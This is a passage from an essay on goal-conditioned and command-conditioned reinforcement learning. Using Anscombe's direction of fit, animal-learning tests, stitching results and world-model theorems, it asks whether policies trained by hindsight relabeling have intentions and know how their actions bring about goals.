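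*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) removes some of the high-return trajectories before training, then tests targets higher than any return left in the data. Its system, Doctor, generates several candidate actions and uses a learned estimate of their value to choose among them. Given these targets, Doctor tended to choose candidates with high estimated value, which is a sensible response even if it doesn't reach the target.

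Q-Align DT has a similar tendency in theory. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* proves that, as the target grows without limit, the policy approaches always taking the action with the highest estimated value, provided the data cover all actions. A command for a million points then works as a command for as many points as possible. Raising the command to two million would not change the behavior, but this would not show that the policy ignores its commands, because when both targets are out of reach, both call for the highest score the policy can get.

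A decision tree also responds identically to all very high commands, for a different reason. Once the desired return is above the highest threshold in the tree, raising it further doesn't change which branches the tree takes. A tree that learned to hit balls would respond to a command for a record speed with a force it had already used, even if a harder hit would have worked. Both systems respond the same way to commands for one million points and two million, so testing whether the command controls their behavior requires swapping between commands they could fulfill.

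## Whether missing the command counts as a failure

Even a policy that responds to its commands will sometimes miss them. For example, a robot told to reach room A may end up in room B. The mistake is in what the robot did if the command works like an intention, but if the command is closer to a prediction, the mistake is in the command, which falsely predicted that the robot would reach A.

### The shopper and the detective

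Anscombe illustrated this difference with a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopping list includes butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and he can't correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and changing the word does correct it. Even if the two lists contained the same words, they would differ in direction of fit, because the purchases are supposed to match the shopper's list, while the detective's list is supposed to match the purchases.

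If the man wrote the shopping list himself, it expresses his intention, and if his wife gave it to him, it is an order. In both cases, a mismatch between the list and what he buys is a mistake in his shopping. Direction of fit therefore distinguishes orders and intentions from records, but not from each other. A command that worked like the shopping list could still express only the goal of the person who gave it. If it worked like the detective's list instead, it would be neither an order nor an intention.

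Anscombe's example is about people, and applying it to command-conditioned policies gives one answer during a run and another after it. During the run, the command works like a shopping list that the policy is supposed to follow. Afterward, hindsight relabeling changes the command to match what the policy actually achieved. The network receives both kinds of command through the same input.

Ruth Millikan has argued that one representation can have both directions of fit. A honeybee's dance, for example, describes where the nectar is and also directs other bees to it. A command also has both, but at different times. In training it describes a result that has already happened, and in use it specifies one that has not happened yet.

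### One missed attempt

Suppose the robot is being trained with GCSL. Given the command "reach A", it turns right at a junction and ends up in B. The program stores the right turn as the correct action for "reach B". In *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, Zhang and Stadie (2022) write that the agent "may pretend post hoc" that the states it reached were its goals all along.

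The training loss for this example concerns only the recorded action and the new command:

$$-\log \pi(\text{right} \mid \text{junction},\ \text{reach B}).$$

This loss doesn't include the probability of turning right under "reach A", although that probability produced the miss. Training may still change it, since the network uses the same parameters for both commands, but it could go up as easily as down.

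Now suppose a second robot has the command "reach B" and takes the same route. Its run produces the same training examples, so the network cannot learn from them that one robot missed its command and the other fulfilled it. This is still true when UDRL keeps only the best episodes, because a run that earned 150 points may drop out of the buffer whether the command was for 200 points or 150.

The loss penalizes only wrong guesses about which action the robot took. During training, the network receives a result and guesses the action that came before it, and the program corrects the guess to match the record. The policy may still get better at reaching A over many rounds, as the earlier results on repeated relabeling show, but it does so by imitating runs that passed through A, not by correcting runs that missed it.

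Schmidhuber's main recurrent design rewrites the network's history, in both training and use, so that every past command appears to have been met. The network therefore never receives a history that contains a missed command, and it cannot learn how to respond to one.

### Keeping the original goal

Hindsight experience replay can keep a record of the miss by storing the robot's run with its original goal, A, and a reward of −1 for every step, alongside the relabeled version. Once another run has reached A, Q-learning can learn from the comparison that turning right was a mistake.

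However, if no run has ever reached A, every action has led only to rewards of −1, and the failures don't show what to change. The method also needs a reward function, so a designer has to specify how close to the goal counts as reaching it.

Zhang and Stadie compared the two ways of learning from relabeled runs and found that Q-learning did better than imitation. Adding imitation of every relabeled action to Q-learning made it worse. Imitation helped only when they restricted it to actions that brought the agent closer to the goal by the $Q$-function's estimate. They explain that a recorded action is sure to be a best choice only for reaching the next state, and may have been a detour for reaching a state 30 steps later.

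Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, found a way to keep the original goal without a reward function. Their method, GCSL with negative feedback, uses every run twice. Its network estimates, for each action, the probability that taking it will lead to the goal, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. For relabeled goals, training moves the estimate for the recorded action toward 1, and a weaker term pulls the estimates for all actions toward 0. For the original goal $g$, it adds a second loss:

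$$L_o = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T-t}\, H\big(p_\theta(\text{success} \mid s_t, a_t, g),\ p_\varphi(s_T, g)\big)\right].$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the network's estimate and $p_\varphi(s_T, g)$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how close the final state $s_T$ is to the goal $g$. $H$ is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch that is smallest when the estimate equals the score. The factor $\gamma^{T-t}$ gives less weight to actions taken long before the end.

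Suppose the robot's network estimated a 0.7 chance that turning right leads to A, and the closeness score for B and A is 0.05. The loss is then 1.16, and it falls to 0.20 if the estimate drops to 0.05. Training on this run therefore makes the right turn less attractive under "reach A" and more attractive under "reach B".

The closeness score comes from a second network trained on the agent's own runs. Its positive examples are pairs of states at most a few steps apart (five in the main experiments) in the same run. Its negative examples are pairs that are further apart or come from different runs. Two points on either side of a wall can therefore count as distant even if their coordinates are almost the same.

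Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks with a fixed set of possible moves:

- moving a point through open space
- moving it around a circular obstacle
- moving it between four connected rooms
- finding a position and orientation from 64 range-sensor readings instead of coordinates
- pushing a puck to a target with a robot arm and then moving the arm to a target of its own

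They compared it with GCSL, a weighted version of GCSL, two versions of hindsight experience replay, and contrastive goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, which learns to distinguish states that followed an action from states in other runs. The table gives the average final distance from the commanded goal over five training runs, so lower is better.

| Task | GCSL | Hindsight experience replay with Q-learning | GCSL with negative feedback |
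|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 0.187 | 0.066 | 0.085 |
| Obstacle | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.152 |
| Four rooms | 0.781 | 0.658 | 0.495 |
| Range sensor, position | 0.435 | 0.734 | 0.344 |
| Range sensor, orientation | 0.749 | 1.597 | 0.555 |
| Pushing, puck | 0.306 | 0.463 | 0.078 |
| Pushing, arm | 0.384 | 0.321 | 0.205 |

Outside open space, negative feedback had the lowest average of all six methods on every measure. Some of the gaps are small, given only five runs. With the range sensor, for example, weighted GCSL came within 0.379 of the commanded position. In separate tasks with continuous movements, plain GCSL was better at reaching a point with a robot arm (0.013 against 0.036) but much worse at pushing an object (0.165 against 0.049).

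The comparison with hindsight experience replay is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues based its reward on the distance between observations. Two distant places can produce similar sensor readings, so the reward may have been misleading. Their test of the method's separate parts better isolates the effect of the original goal. On the obstacle task with no initial random runs, a version trained only on relabeled goals got stuck, a version trained only on original goals improved slowly, and the full method did best.

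The researchers also tried to build a bad habit into each method by training it to move right for ten updates before the experiment began. GCSL never recovered, because relabeling counted each run to the right as a success at reaching something on the right. The method with negative feedback recovered almost completely, but so did the contrastive method, which never uses the original goal. Hindsight experience replay with Q-learning did not recover, even though it keeps the original goal. Registering a miss is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for breaking a habit of this kind.

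Negative feedback also doesn't show why a run failed. If the robot takes the right route to A and someone shuts a door in front of it, training lowers the estimate for every action along that route. A shopper who comes home without butter because the shops had none hasn't made a mistake, but this method would treat him as if he had. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that separating bad actions from disturbances, faulty motors and impossible goals would need additional mechanisms.

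Negative feedback still corrects only a prediction, the network's estimate that turning right would lead to A, but people often correct their actions in the same way. A shopper who learns that the yellow tub contains margarine revises his belief about the tub, keeps "butter" on his list, and takes a different tub next week. In GCSL with negative feedback, the command "reach A" also stays the same, and the agent changes how it tries to fulfill it.

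### Relabeling as a guess about the goal

*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues, 2020) interprets relabeling as an inference rather than a pretense. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behavior which reward function the agent was probably trying to maximize. On this account, relabeling similarly infers which task a past run would have been the best way to do. The paper calls these inferred tasks "hindsight intentions".

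For a trajectory $\tau$ and a possible task $\psi$ with reward function $r_\psi$, the probability of the task is

$$q(\psi \mid \tau) \propto p(\psi)\, \exp\Big(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t, a_t) - \log Z(\psi)\Big).$$

The first factor is how common the task is. The sum is the reward the trajectory would have earned on that task, and $\log Z(\psi)$ corrects for how easily trajectories in general earn reward on it. Without the correction, almost every trajectory would be assigned to an easy task. Suppose a trajectory would earn 10 on an easy task and 5 on a hard one, and the corrections are 10 and 3. Subtracting the corrections gives scores of 0 and 2, so if the two tasks are equally common, the hard task has a probability of 0.88 even though the trajectory would earn less on it.

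Ordinary relabeling with the final state is a special case in which the reward is minus infinity for ending anywhere except the goal and 0 otherwise. The only goal with nonzero probability is then the state where the run ended, so no run counts as a miss. A detective reasoning this way would see margarine in the man's basket and conclude that he had set out to buy margarine.

With the general formula, however, a run that ends one step from A can still count as a probable attempt at A if the reward falls gradually with distance from the goal. Whether a near miss counts therefore depends on the chosen reward functions. Eysenbach and colleagues' method also requires the user to specify the set of possible tasks, and it cannot infer a goal outside that set.

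The inferred goals need not include the one the agent had. Eysenbach and colleagues give an example with two recorded paths that cross, one from A to B and the other from C to D. For the start of the first path, the method infers both B and D as likely intentions, though that run never went to D. This is useful for training, since the early moves suit either destination, but it gives at best a list of candidates for what the agent intended.

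With a command-conditioned policy there is also no need to guess the goal, because the program records the original command. Eysenbach and colleagues still infer a goal from each run. They treat the original commands as just one possible set of labels and prove that the inferred labels are at least as good for their training objective. The inference selects the goal for which the run is most useful as an example, which may not be the goal that produced it.

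They also prove a lower bound on how much relabeling helps, which depends on how much the inferred goals differ from the commanded ones. They expect a large benefit when the agent acts at random and none once its policy is optimal. An optimal policy's runs already have the right labels, just as the detective's list matches the shopping list when the man buys everything on it. The two lists still have different directions of fit, but the difference would show only if the man's purchases didn't match his shopping list.

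Inferring an intention afterward makes more sense when the agent had one and nobody recorded it. Eysenbach and colleagues took 900 demonstrations of nine manipulation tasks, removed the task labels and inferred them again. Policies trained on the inferred labels earned much more reward than policies that imitated the demonstrations without labels. The inference recovered information about what the demonstrator was doing. When the data come from a robot moving at random, there is no such information to recover, but the method still assigns a goal to every run.

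### Where else a standard could come from

The comparison with the detective concerns training, and someone who thinks the command is a goal can answer that its direction of fit shows during use. Suppose the lander is commanded to earn 200 points in 300 steps and has earned 20 after 100 steps. The program now commands 180 points in the remaining 200 steps, whereas a lander on schedule would need about 133. The shortfall changes the network's input, and a well-trained network responds with actions that earn points faster. The program subtracts earned points as a shopper crosses items off a list, leaving the points still to be earned.

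This reply is right about what happens during a run. The command passes the earlier test for setting a standard, because the system corrects its actions when the outcome departs from the command, much as a shopper corrects what he buys to match his list. But if a run commanded to earn 200 points earns only 160 and goes into the training data, relabeling changes the command to match the result, much as a detective corrects his record to match what the shopper bought. The run then becomes a perfect example of earning 160 points.

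Another reply is that the standard for failure need not come from the training loss. A shopper who buys margarine by mistake every week is still making a mistake, even if she never learns from it. Direction of fit concerns where the fault lies, not whether anyone corrects it. A user who asks for room A and gets room B will complain about the robot, not her request. Researchers apply the same standard when they test these policies. Zhang and colleagues measured GCSL by its distance from the commanded goal, although its training had discarded that goal after every run.

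Designers can also add their own rules to relabeling, so that a run that breaks them can't become a successful example of reaching a goal. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, any move into a danger zone counted as a failure for both the original and the relabeled goal, wherever the run ended. In another, trips between two opposite corners had to pass through a particular third corner, and the program discarded relabeled segments that skipped it.

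These replies show that a missed command can be a real failure. They give less support to the claim that the command is the policy's own intention, because the standard comes from the people who use or design the system. When the man's wife writes the list, her order is enough to make buying margarine instead of butter a mistake. The list also expresses his intention only if he himself set out to buy butter.

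Finally, a child may learn what an action does before she can intend to do it. A baby babbles without trying to say anything in particular, discovers which movements make which sounds, and later makes those sounds on purpose. If her early learning resembles relabeling, then training a policy by relabeling doesn't rule out that it has intentions.

Schmidhuber draws a similar comparison when he describes how to teach a robot to imitate people. The robot first makes a movement, perhaps by accident, and a person copies it on video. The program then trains the robot to respond to that video with its original movement. Later the person demonstrates something new, and the robot tries to imitate it. Schmidhuber suggests this may explain why parents imitate their babies' babbling.

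In his procedure, though, the person decides whether an imitation is good enough. If it isn't, she copies the failed attempt, which gives the robot another correct example of what it did. A child who tries to say "ball" and hears herself say "bah" can notice the difference and try again before an adult reacts. Relabeling alone gives a policy no way to do this. A frozen feed-forward policy that misses A will start its next attempt from the same place with the same action probabilities.

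## Whether the policy knows how its actions bring about the goal

A woman who finds the front door of a library locked can try the side entrance because she knows it also leads inside. Without that knowledge, noticing that she hasn't got in would help her little. A command-conditioned policy learns which actions came before which outcomes, which may or may not amount to knowing what its actions do. Psychologists face a similar question about animals, which can't explain why they act, and have devised two tests for such knowledge.

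### Two tests from animal learning

A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it expects the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed counting an animal's action as intentional only if it depends on a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action causes that outcome. Experimenters can change the desire or the belief and see whether the behavior changes too.

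The devaluation test changes the desire. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, who trained animals to press a lever for food and then paired the food with a drug that causes nausea. Adams returned them to the lever but delivered no food, so they could not learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Animals with moderate training pressed less anyway. They seem to have combined two things they learned separately, that pressing produces the food and that the food is bad.

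After much longer training, however, animals keep responding even though the outcome has lost its value, as *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* explains. Psychologists call this behavior a habit.

The contingency test changes the link between action and outcome. In the version that *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then deliver the food whether or not it presses. The animal presses less even though it still gets food, which suggests that it tracks whether pressing makes a difference. Experimenters can also break the link by making the action stop working.

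### A grid with a new wall

Suppose a robot moves around a three-by-three grid and receives only its current square as its state. It starts in the left square of the middle row. It moves right twice when commanded to reach the right square of that row, and moves up when commanded to reach the top-left square, with no retraining.

The robot's behavior changes as soon as nobody wants the old outcome, but this is because the user gives it a different goal. That does not amount to passing the devaluation test, which examines whether the learner can work out for itself that an action is no longer worthwhile, as Adams's animals had to do with pressing.

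A command for a return gives a closer comparison. Suppose the right-hand square has always given 10 points, and the designers change it to subtract 10. They can even put the robot on that square so that it receives the loss, much as Adams's animals received their reward together with the drug. If the policy stays frozen and the next command is for 10 points, the robot still heads for the right-hand square, because that is where 10 points came from in its training data.

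For the contingency test, suppose someone builds a wall between the middle square and the right-hand one. The robot moves to the middle, tries to go right and stays where it is. The network then receives the same square and destination as before, so its action probabilities are the same. If it always takes the most probable action, it pushes against the wall until the episode ends. If it samples its actions, it may eventually go up by chance and get around the wall. A time limit in the command would change the input at every step and might change the action, but only because time was passing.

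A person would also walk into a door she didn't know was locked, but afterward she would avoid that door when going to any other room behind it. The frozen policy would walk into the wall again under any command that used to require the same passage.

Retraining fixes this only if the new data outweigh the old. Suppose the command has no time limit, and the buffer holds 90 old segments in which the robot reached the right-hand square by moving right from the middle one, and 10 new segments in which it went up and around. The behavior function then gives "right" a probability of 0.9, even though that move no longer works. The designers have to remove the old segments or wait until new ones displace them.

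A policy with a memory might not need retraining. Decision Transformer takes its recent history as input, which would include the failed move. If its training data covered many grids with walls in different places, it could have learned to go around the obstacle whenever a move changes nothing. It would then pass the test with frozen parameters, because its designers had prepared it for this kind of change.

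However, an agent can also get around walls without knowing where anything is. A robot will find its way out of many mazes just by keeping its right hand on the wall. Commenters discuss this case under the forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, which compares goal-directed behavior with reinforcement learning that uses a model of the environment, and habits with learning that doesn't. One commenter considers the wall-following robot somewhat goal-directed, although it is hard to find a model in it. The commenter also thinks that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that strong game-playing systems can have it without a model.

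Failing a test can be misleading too. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if the devaluation was inadequate, because a participant who still wants the snack has a good reason to keep working for it. Similarly, a policy can't respond to a wall that doesn't appear in its input, so a fair test has to make the wall observable in some way.

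### An outcome as a goal or as a cue

The thought of an outcome could also produce the right action without any belief that the action causes the outcome. If a rat has often tasted sugar when pressing a lever, the thought of sugar might trigger pressing. *Triggering Avoidance* attributes an account of this kind to Rescorla, in which a stimulus brings an outcome to mind and the thought of that outcome activates a response. The thought then acts as a cue, and the response can follow whether or not the animal wants the outcome.

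Command-conditioned policies seem to fit this account well, because relabeling trains the network to output an action when given an outcome. Someone who chooses actions for their consequences starts instead from each available action and works out what it would lead to.

In 2009, Sanne de Wit and Anthony Dickinson reviewed associative theories of goal-directed behavior, including theories on which an outcome acts as a cue. One way to tell a cue from a goal is to combine a reminder of the outcome with devaluation. Suppose a person learns to press a key for popcorn and separately learns that a picture goes with popcorn. If the picture makes her press the key more even when she is full, the thought of popcorn is probably triggering the response. *Triggering Avoidance* reports an experiment with unpleasant outcomes in which devaluing the outcome did not change the influence of such reminders.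 It also cites a study in which eating until full did not change the influence of food reminders, but describes the results of human studies as conflicting.

*Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment with rats in which two signals and two responses were equally associated with the same outcome, but each signal determined which response would earn it. Devaluing the outcome affected only the response that was correct for the current signal. If the thought of the outcome had merely triggered responses, it should have triggered both equally. A direct link from each signal to a response would explain which response the rats made, but not why it was sensitive to the outcome's value. According to the paper, it is more likely that each signal selected a particular relation between a response and an outcome.

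A policy's command is also more than a simple cue, because "reach the right-hand square" requires different moves from different squares. The behavior function depends on the state, the outcome and the action together, as the rats' behavior seems to. But a rat can stop wanting the food, whereas a standard policy treats any commanded outcome as one to produce and has no separate measure of the outcome's value that could fall.

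One could test for a cue effect by giving the robot commands that mention an outcome to avoid, such as "reach the right-hand square without crossing the middle one". If mentioning the middle square made the robot more likely to go there, that part of the command would be working as a cue.

### Joining two trips into one

An agent that knows what its actions lead to should also be able to combine what it has learned on different occasions. Suppose a robot's data contain trips from A to B and trips from B to C, but no trip from A to C. A person with these records would see that she can get from A to C by going through B. Finding a route by combining parts of different trajectories is called stitching.

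Counting cannot connect separate trips. No recorded segment starts at A and later reaches C, so there are no counts for the command "reach C" at A, and more trips of the same kinds would not add any. The same command has a clear answer at B, so the policy lacks only the information that going toward B is a way to get to C. A user could command B first and then C, but this would rely on the user's knowledge of how the trips connect.

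Q-learning learns the route from A to C by bootstrapping. Once it has learned that C is reachable from B, it passes that value back to the action that leads from A to B. An agent still training by GCSL could also learn the route if it happened to travel from A to C, since relabeling would turn that trip into an example. A frozen policy, or one that learns from fixed records, depends on its network generalizing.

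Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, tested whether networks generalize in this way. They found that a standard set of maze tasks designed to test stitching mostly used pairs of starts and goals that also occurred together in the training data, so a policy could do well without stitching. They therefore collected new data in which each recorded policy stayed in its own region of a maze, with only a small overlap between regions, and then commanded trips between regions.

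Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler network that also learns from relabeled trajectories, both did poorly on these trips. Training Decision Transformer on 10 million steps, ten times as many as before, barely improved its performance, and adding layers made no difference.

Some of the successes Ghugare and colleagues saw were accidental. In one tiny world of five states, Decision Transformer found the unseen route in three of ten training runs. Varying its inputs showed that in those three runs it ignored the goal at the starting state and always made the move that happened to be right. In the other seven, it ignored the state and always made the move paired with that goal in the training data. In a second world of seven states, all ten runs succeeded because the network ignored the goal at the start. When the researchers changed the data in each world so that the right first move depended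 on the goal, none of the runs succeeded. A policy can therefore succeed on a new combination of start and goal without using its command at the crucial point, so a successful trip from A to C isn't enough to show that it knows how the trips connect.

Their remedy adds training examples. Suppose one example records that turning left at A led to B. The program groups all recorded states by how close they are, picks a state from the same group as B, and follows the trajectory that passed through it. If that trajectory went on to C, the program adds an example in which turning left is the right action at A for the command "reach C". With this change, RvS succeeded more often on five of the six main maze tasks. Across ten environments, gains reached up to a factor of 2.5.

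The method needs a measure of distance between states, and with a poor one it could join two places on opposite sides of a wall. The training program, rather than the network, infers that whatever leads to B also leads toward C, and the network learns the conclusion. A frozen policy still can't make the same kind of inference about a connection that appears after training.

Researchers have since tried other ways to close the gap. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with $Q$-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) supplements supervised learning with a step that maximizes the estimated probability of reaching the goal. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) changes how the network represents states, without using Q-learning or explicit planning. Both change what the network learns instead of relying on more data or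 layers.

Size may help other kinds of learner. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, trained agents to carry boxes across a grid. None of these agents imitated relabeled actions. They all learned to estimate the value or likelihood of reaching a goal, some with bootstrapping and some without. The experiments used two kinds of task:

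- In one task, the agents learned to move boxes from one quarter of the grid to a neighboring quarter, and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite one. A deep Q-network did this almost perfectly with one box but never with four. The methods without bootstrapping did much worse on the diagonal task than on their training task even with one box.
- In the other task, one of three boxes was already in place during training, and the agents then had to move all three. Most methods did nearly as well as in training, including some without bootstrapping. Larger networks narrowed the remaining gap.

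The failures in the first task show why combining known parts is difficult. An agent could succeed by moving all the boxes to a neighboring quarter and then to the final one, but it sometimes carried one box ahead of the others, which produced an arrangement it had never seen. Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested larger networks only on the second task, where such arrangements don't arise. Their results are therefore evidence against the idea that stitching always requires bootstrapping, but they don't show that a larger Decision Transformer would succeed where Ghugare and colleagues' model failed.

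### What an agent's choices reveal about its environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy able to handle a wide enough range of combined goals must encode a model of how its environment works. This world model is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which give the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.

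Their theorem concerns composite goals, which can contain sequences and alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, $n$, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
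- The agent observes the whole state, has at least two actions to choose from and follows a deterministic policy.
- For every composite goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance.

The number $\delta$ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to an ideal agent. With $\delta = 0.2$, the agent succeeds at least 80 percent as often as the ideal one. Given these assumptions, an observer who sees only the agent's choices can estimate any transition probability $p$ with an error of at most

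$$\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose an action has a 0.3 chance of opening a jammed door, and the agent must try it ten times. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals, that the door opens at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. Each goal requires a different first move, so the agent's first move reveals its choice. With $r = 2$, "more than 2" is the better choice, with a probability of 0.62. With $r = 3$, "at most 3" is better, with a probability of 0.65. An ideal agent therefore switches at 3, and dividing 3 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.3.

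An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, but longer series of attempts reduce the resulting error. At a failure rate of 0.2, the bound on the error is 0.16 with ten attempts (a goal of depth 21) and 0.016 with 1,000 attempts. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode accurate probabilities if it meets the condition for very deep goals.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. For goals up to a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well on average. Each agent had an explicit model of the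 environment and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether an agent without an explicit model would come to encode one.

### Which policies must contain a model

Most command-conditioned policies don't meet the theorem's conditions. A GCSL command names one destination, which is a goal of depth 1, and at that depth the bound gives no information. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be ideal at goals one step ahead without encoding the probabilities. It has to encode which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that is. An agent that picks the better of two actions behaves the same whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.49.

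Schmidhuber's wider commands, which can include any condition that a program can check, could express sequences and alternatives, but the policy would still have to succeed at them. If it can't stitch, it may have no chance of reaching some goals that an ideal agent would reach. Its failure rate is then 1, which makes the bound useless. It would also need a memory, or a program that updates its command, to count the door's openings. Richens and colleagues say the closest match for their setting is agents that accept goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time.

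The theorem doesn't imply that other policies lack this knowledge. The earlier win-or-lose example shows that an exact behavior function can contain it. The earlier policy took $a$ a tenth of the time, and the trained policy takes it with probability 0.5 under "win" and about 0.012 under "lose". Let $w$ be the earlier policy's overall chance of winning. Dividing out its habits, as before, gives

$$P(\text{win} \mid a) = \frac{0.5}{0.1}\,w = 5w, \qquad P(\text{lose} \mid a) = \frac{0.0122}{0.1}\,(1-w) = 0.122\,(1-w).$$

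These two probabilities must add up to 1, so $w$ is 0.18 and the chance of winning with $a$ is 0.9, which is correct. Anyone who knew how often the earlier policy took each action could therefore use the trained policy's probabilities to calculate how well each action works. But the policy doesn't use this information to choose, since it picks the worse action half the time when commanded to "win".

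Richens and colleagues make a related distinction. They say their theorem proves that the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning, and that the theorem supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Because the theorem assumes that the environment never changes, it also allows for an agent with an excellent model of a grid as it was before someone built the wall.

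Later work found limits in the assumption about failure rates. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic policies that act only on the current state and goal. They prove that if such a policy is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is a goal deep enough that the policy fails at a higher rate. For example, an agent that does 99 percent as well as possible at each of 100 independent steps does only 37 percent as well as possible on the whole sequence, and with 500 steps the figure is below 1 percent. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still holds at any fixed depth, but an imperfect agent of this kind can't stay within a fixed failure rate as goals get deeper.

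Lu and colleagues propose testing an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on whether a particular key opens a particular door, its choices reveal an accurate probability for that transition, even if it is wrong about the rest of the building. When the failure rate is small, their bound on the error for such a transition shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the earlier bound. In one comparison at a depth of 100, the new bound was 0.67 percent and the earlier one was 5.31 percent.

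To certify a transition, however, the observer must already know its true probability or have a good estimate of it, so the method can only check an agent's knowledge against facts established some other way. Lu and colleagues also show that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, an observer can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behavior looks competent. The observer therefore can't tell from choices alone whether the agent has a wrong model or plans badly with a right one.

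A maze with 625 squares had a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often went around in circles when it was supposed to write on the paper. Like the agents of Richens and colleagues, this one planned with an explicit model, which it had built from limited experience.

### A map inside a language model

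Researchers can also look inside a network for a model of its environment instead of inferring one from the network's choices. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does this with OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The language model received a text version of a grid, including its walls, and an instruction to reach a goal square one move at a time. The instruction is a command in the broad sense, although GPT-OSS-20B is not a UDRL or GCSL policy.

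Because the walls were in its input, the model could respond to them without retraining. All its moves were optimal on grids with no inner walls, as were about two thirds on the most maze-like grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so its success did not depend on favoring certain directions.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went toward the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two thirds of the time. The paper suggests that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key acted as a cue while the model pursued the goal in its prompt.

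To look for a map, the researchers trained a small separate network, called a probe, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probe identified the contents of about 70 percent of the squares, and usually placed the model's position and the goal within two squares of the truth. It recovered walls less reliably, even though walls determine which routes work. On mid-sized grids it reached 76 percent, compared with 39 percent for a simpler probe.

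The decoded map helps explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map. Overall, though, about 87 percent of the model's moves matched the best moves on the real grid, compared with about 83 percent for the map. The researchers suspect the map scored lower because they reduced each blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several possible squares for the agent and the goal, the map scored higher than the real grid, but this also gave each move more chances to count as correct.

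They also found traces of plans. A second probe used the model's activity just before it began to reason in words, and predicted the next move correctly 42 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. With activity from after the reasoning, this rose to 66 percent. The probe predicted longer sequences of moves better from the activity before reasoning, but it got the first five moves right in only 7 percent of cases. Random guessing would be right in about 0.1 percent, though that is a low baseline because paths often continue in the same direction.

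A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, as with the robots that encoded a new instruction but went to the old object. The researchers therefore replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. Replacing it in a single layer, at the points in the prompt where the probe had found the map, had no effect.
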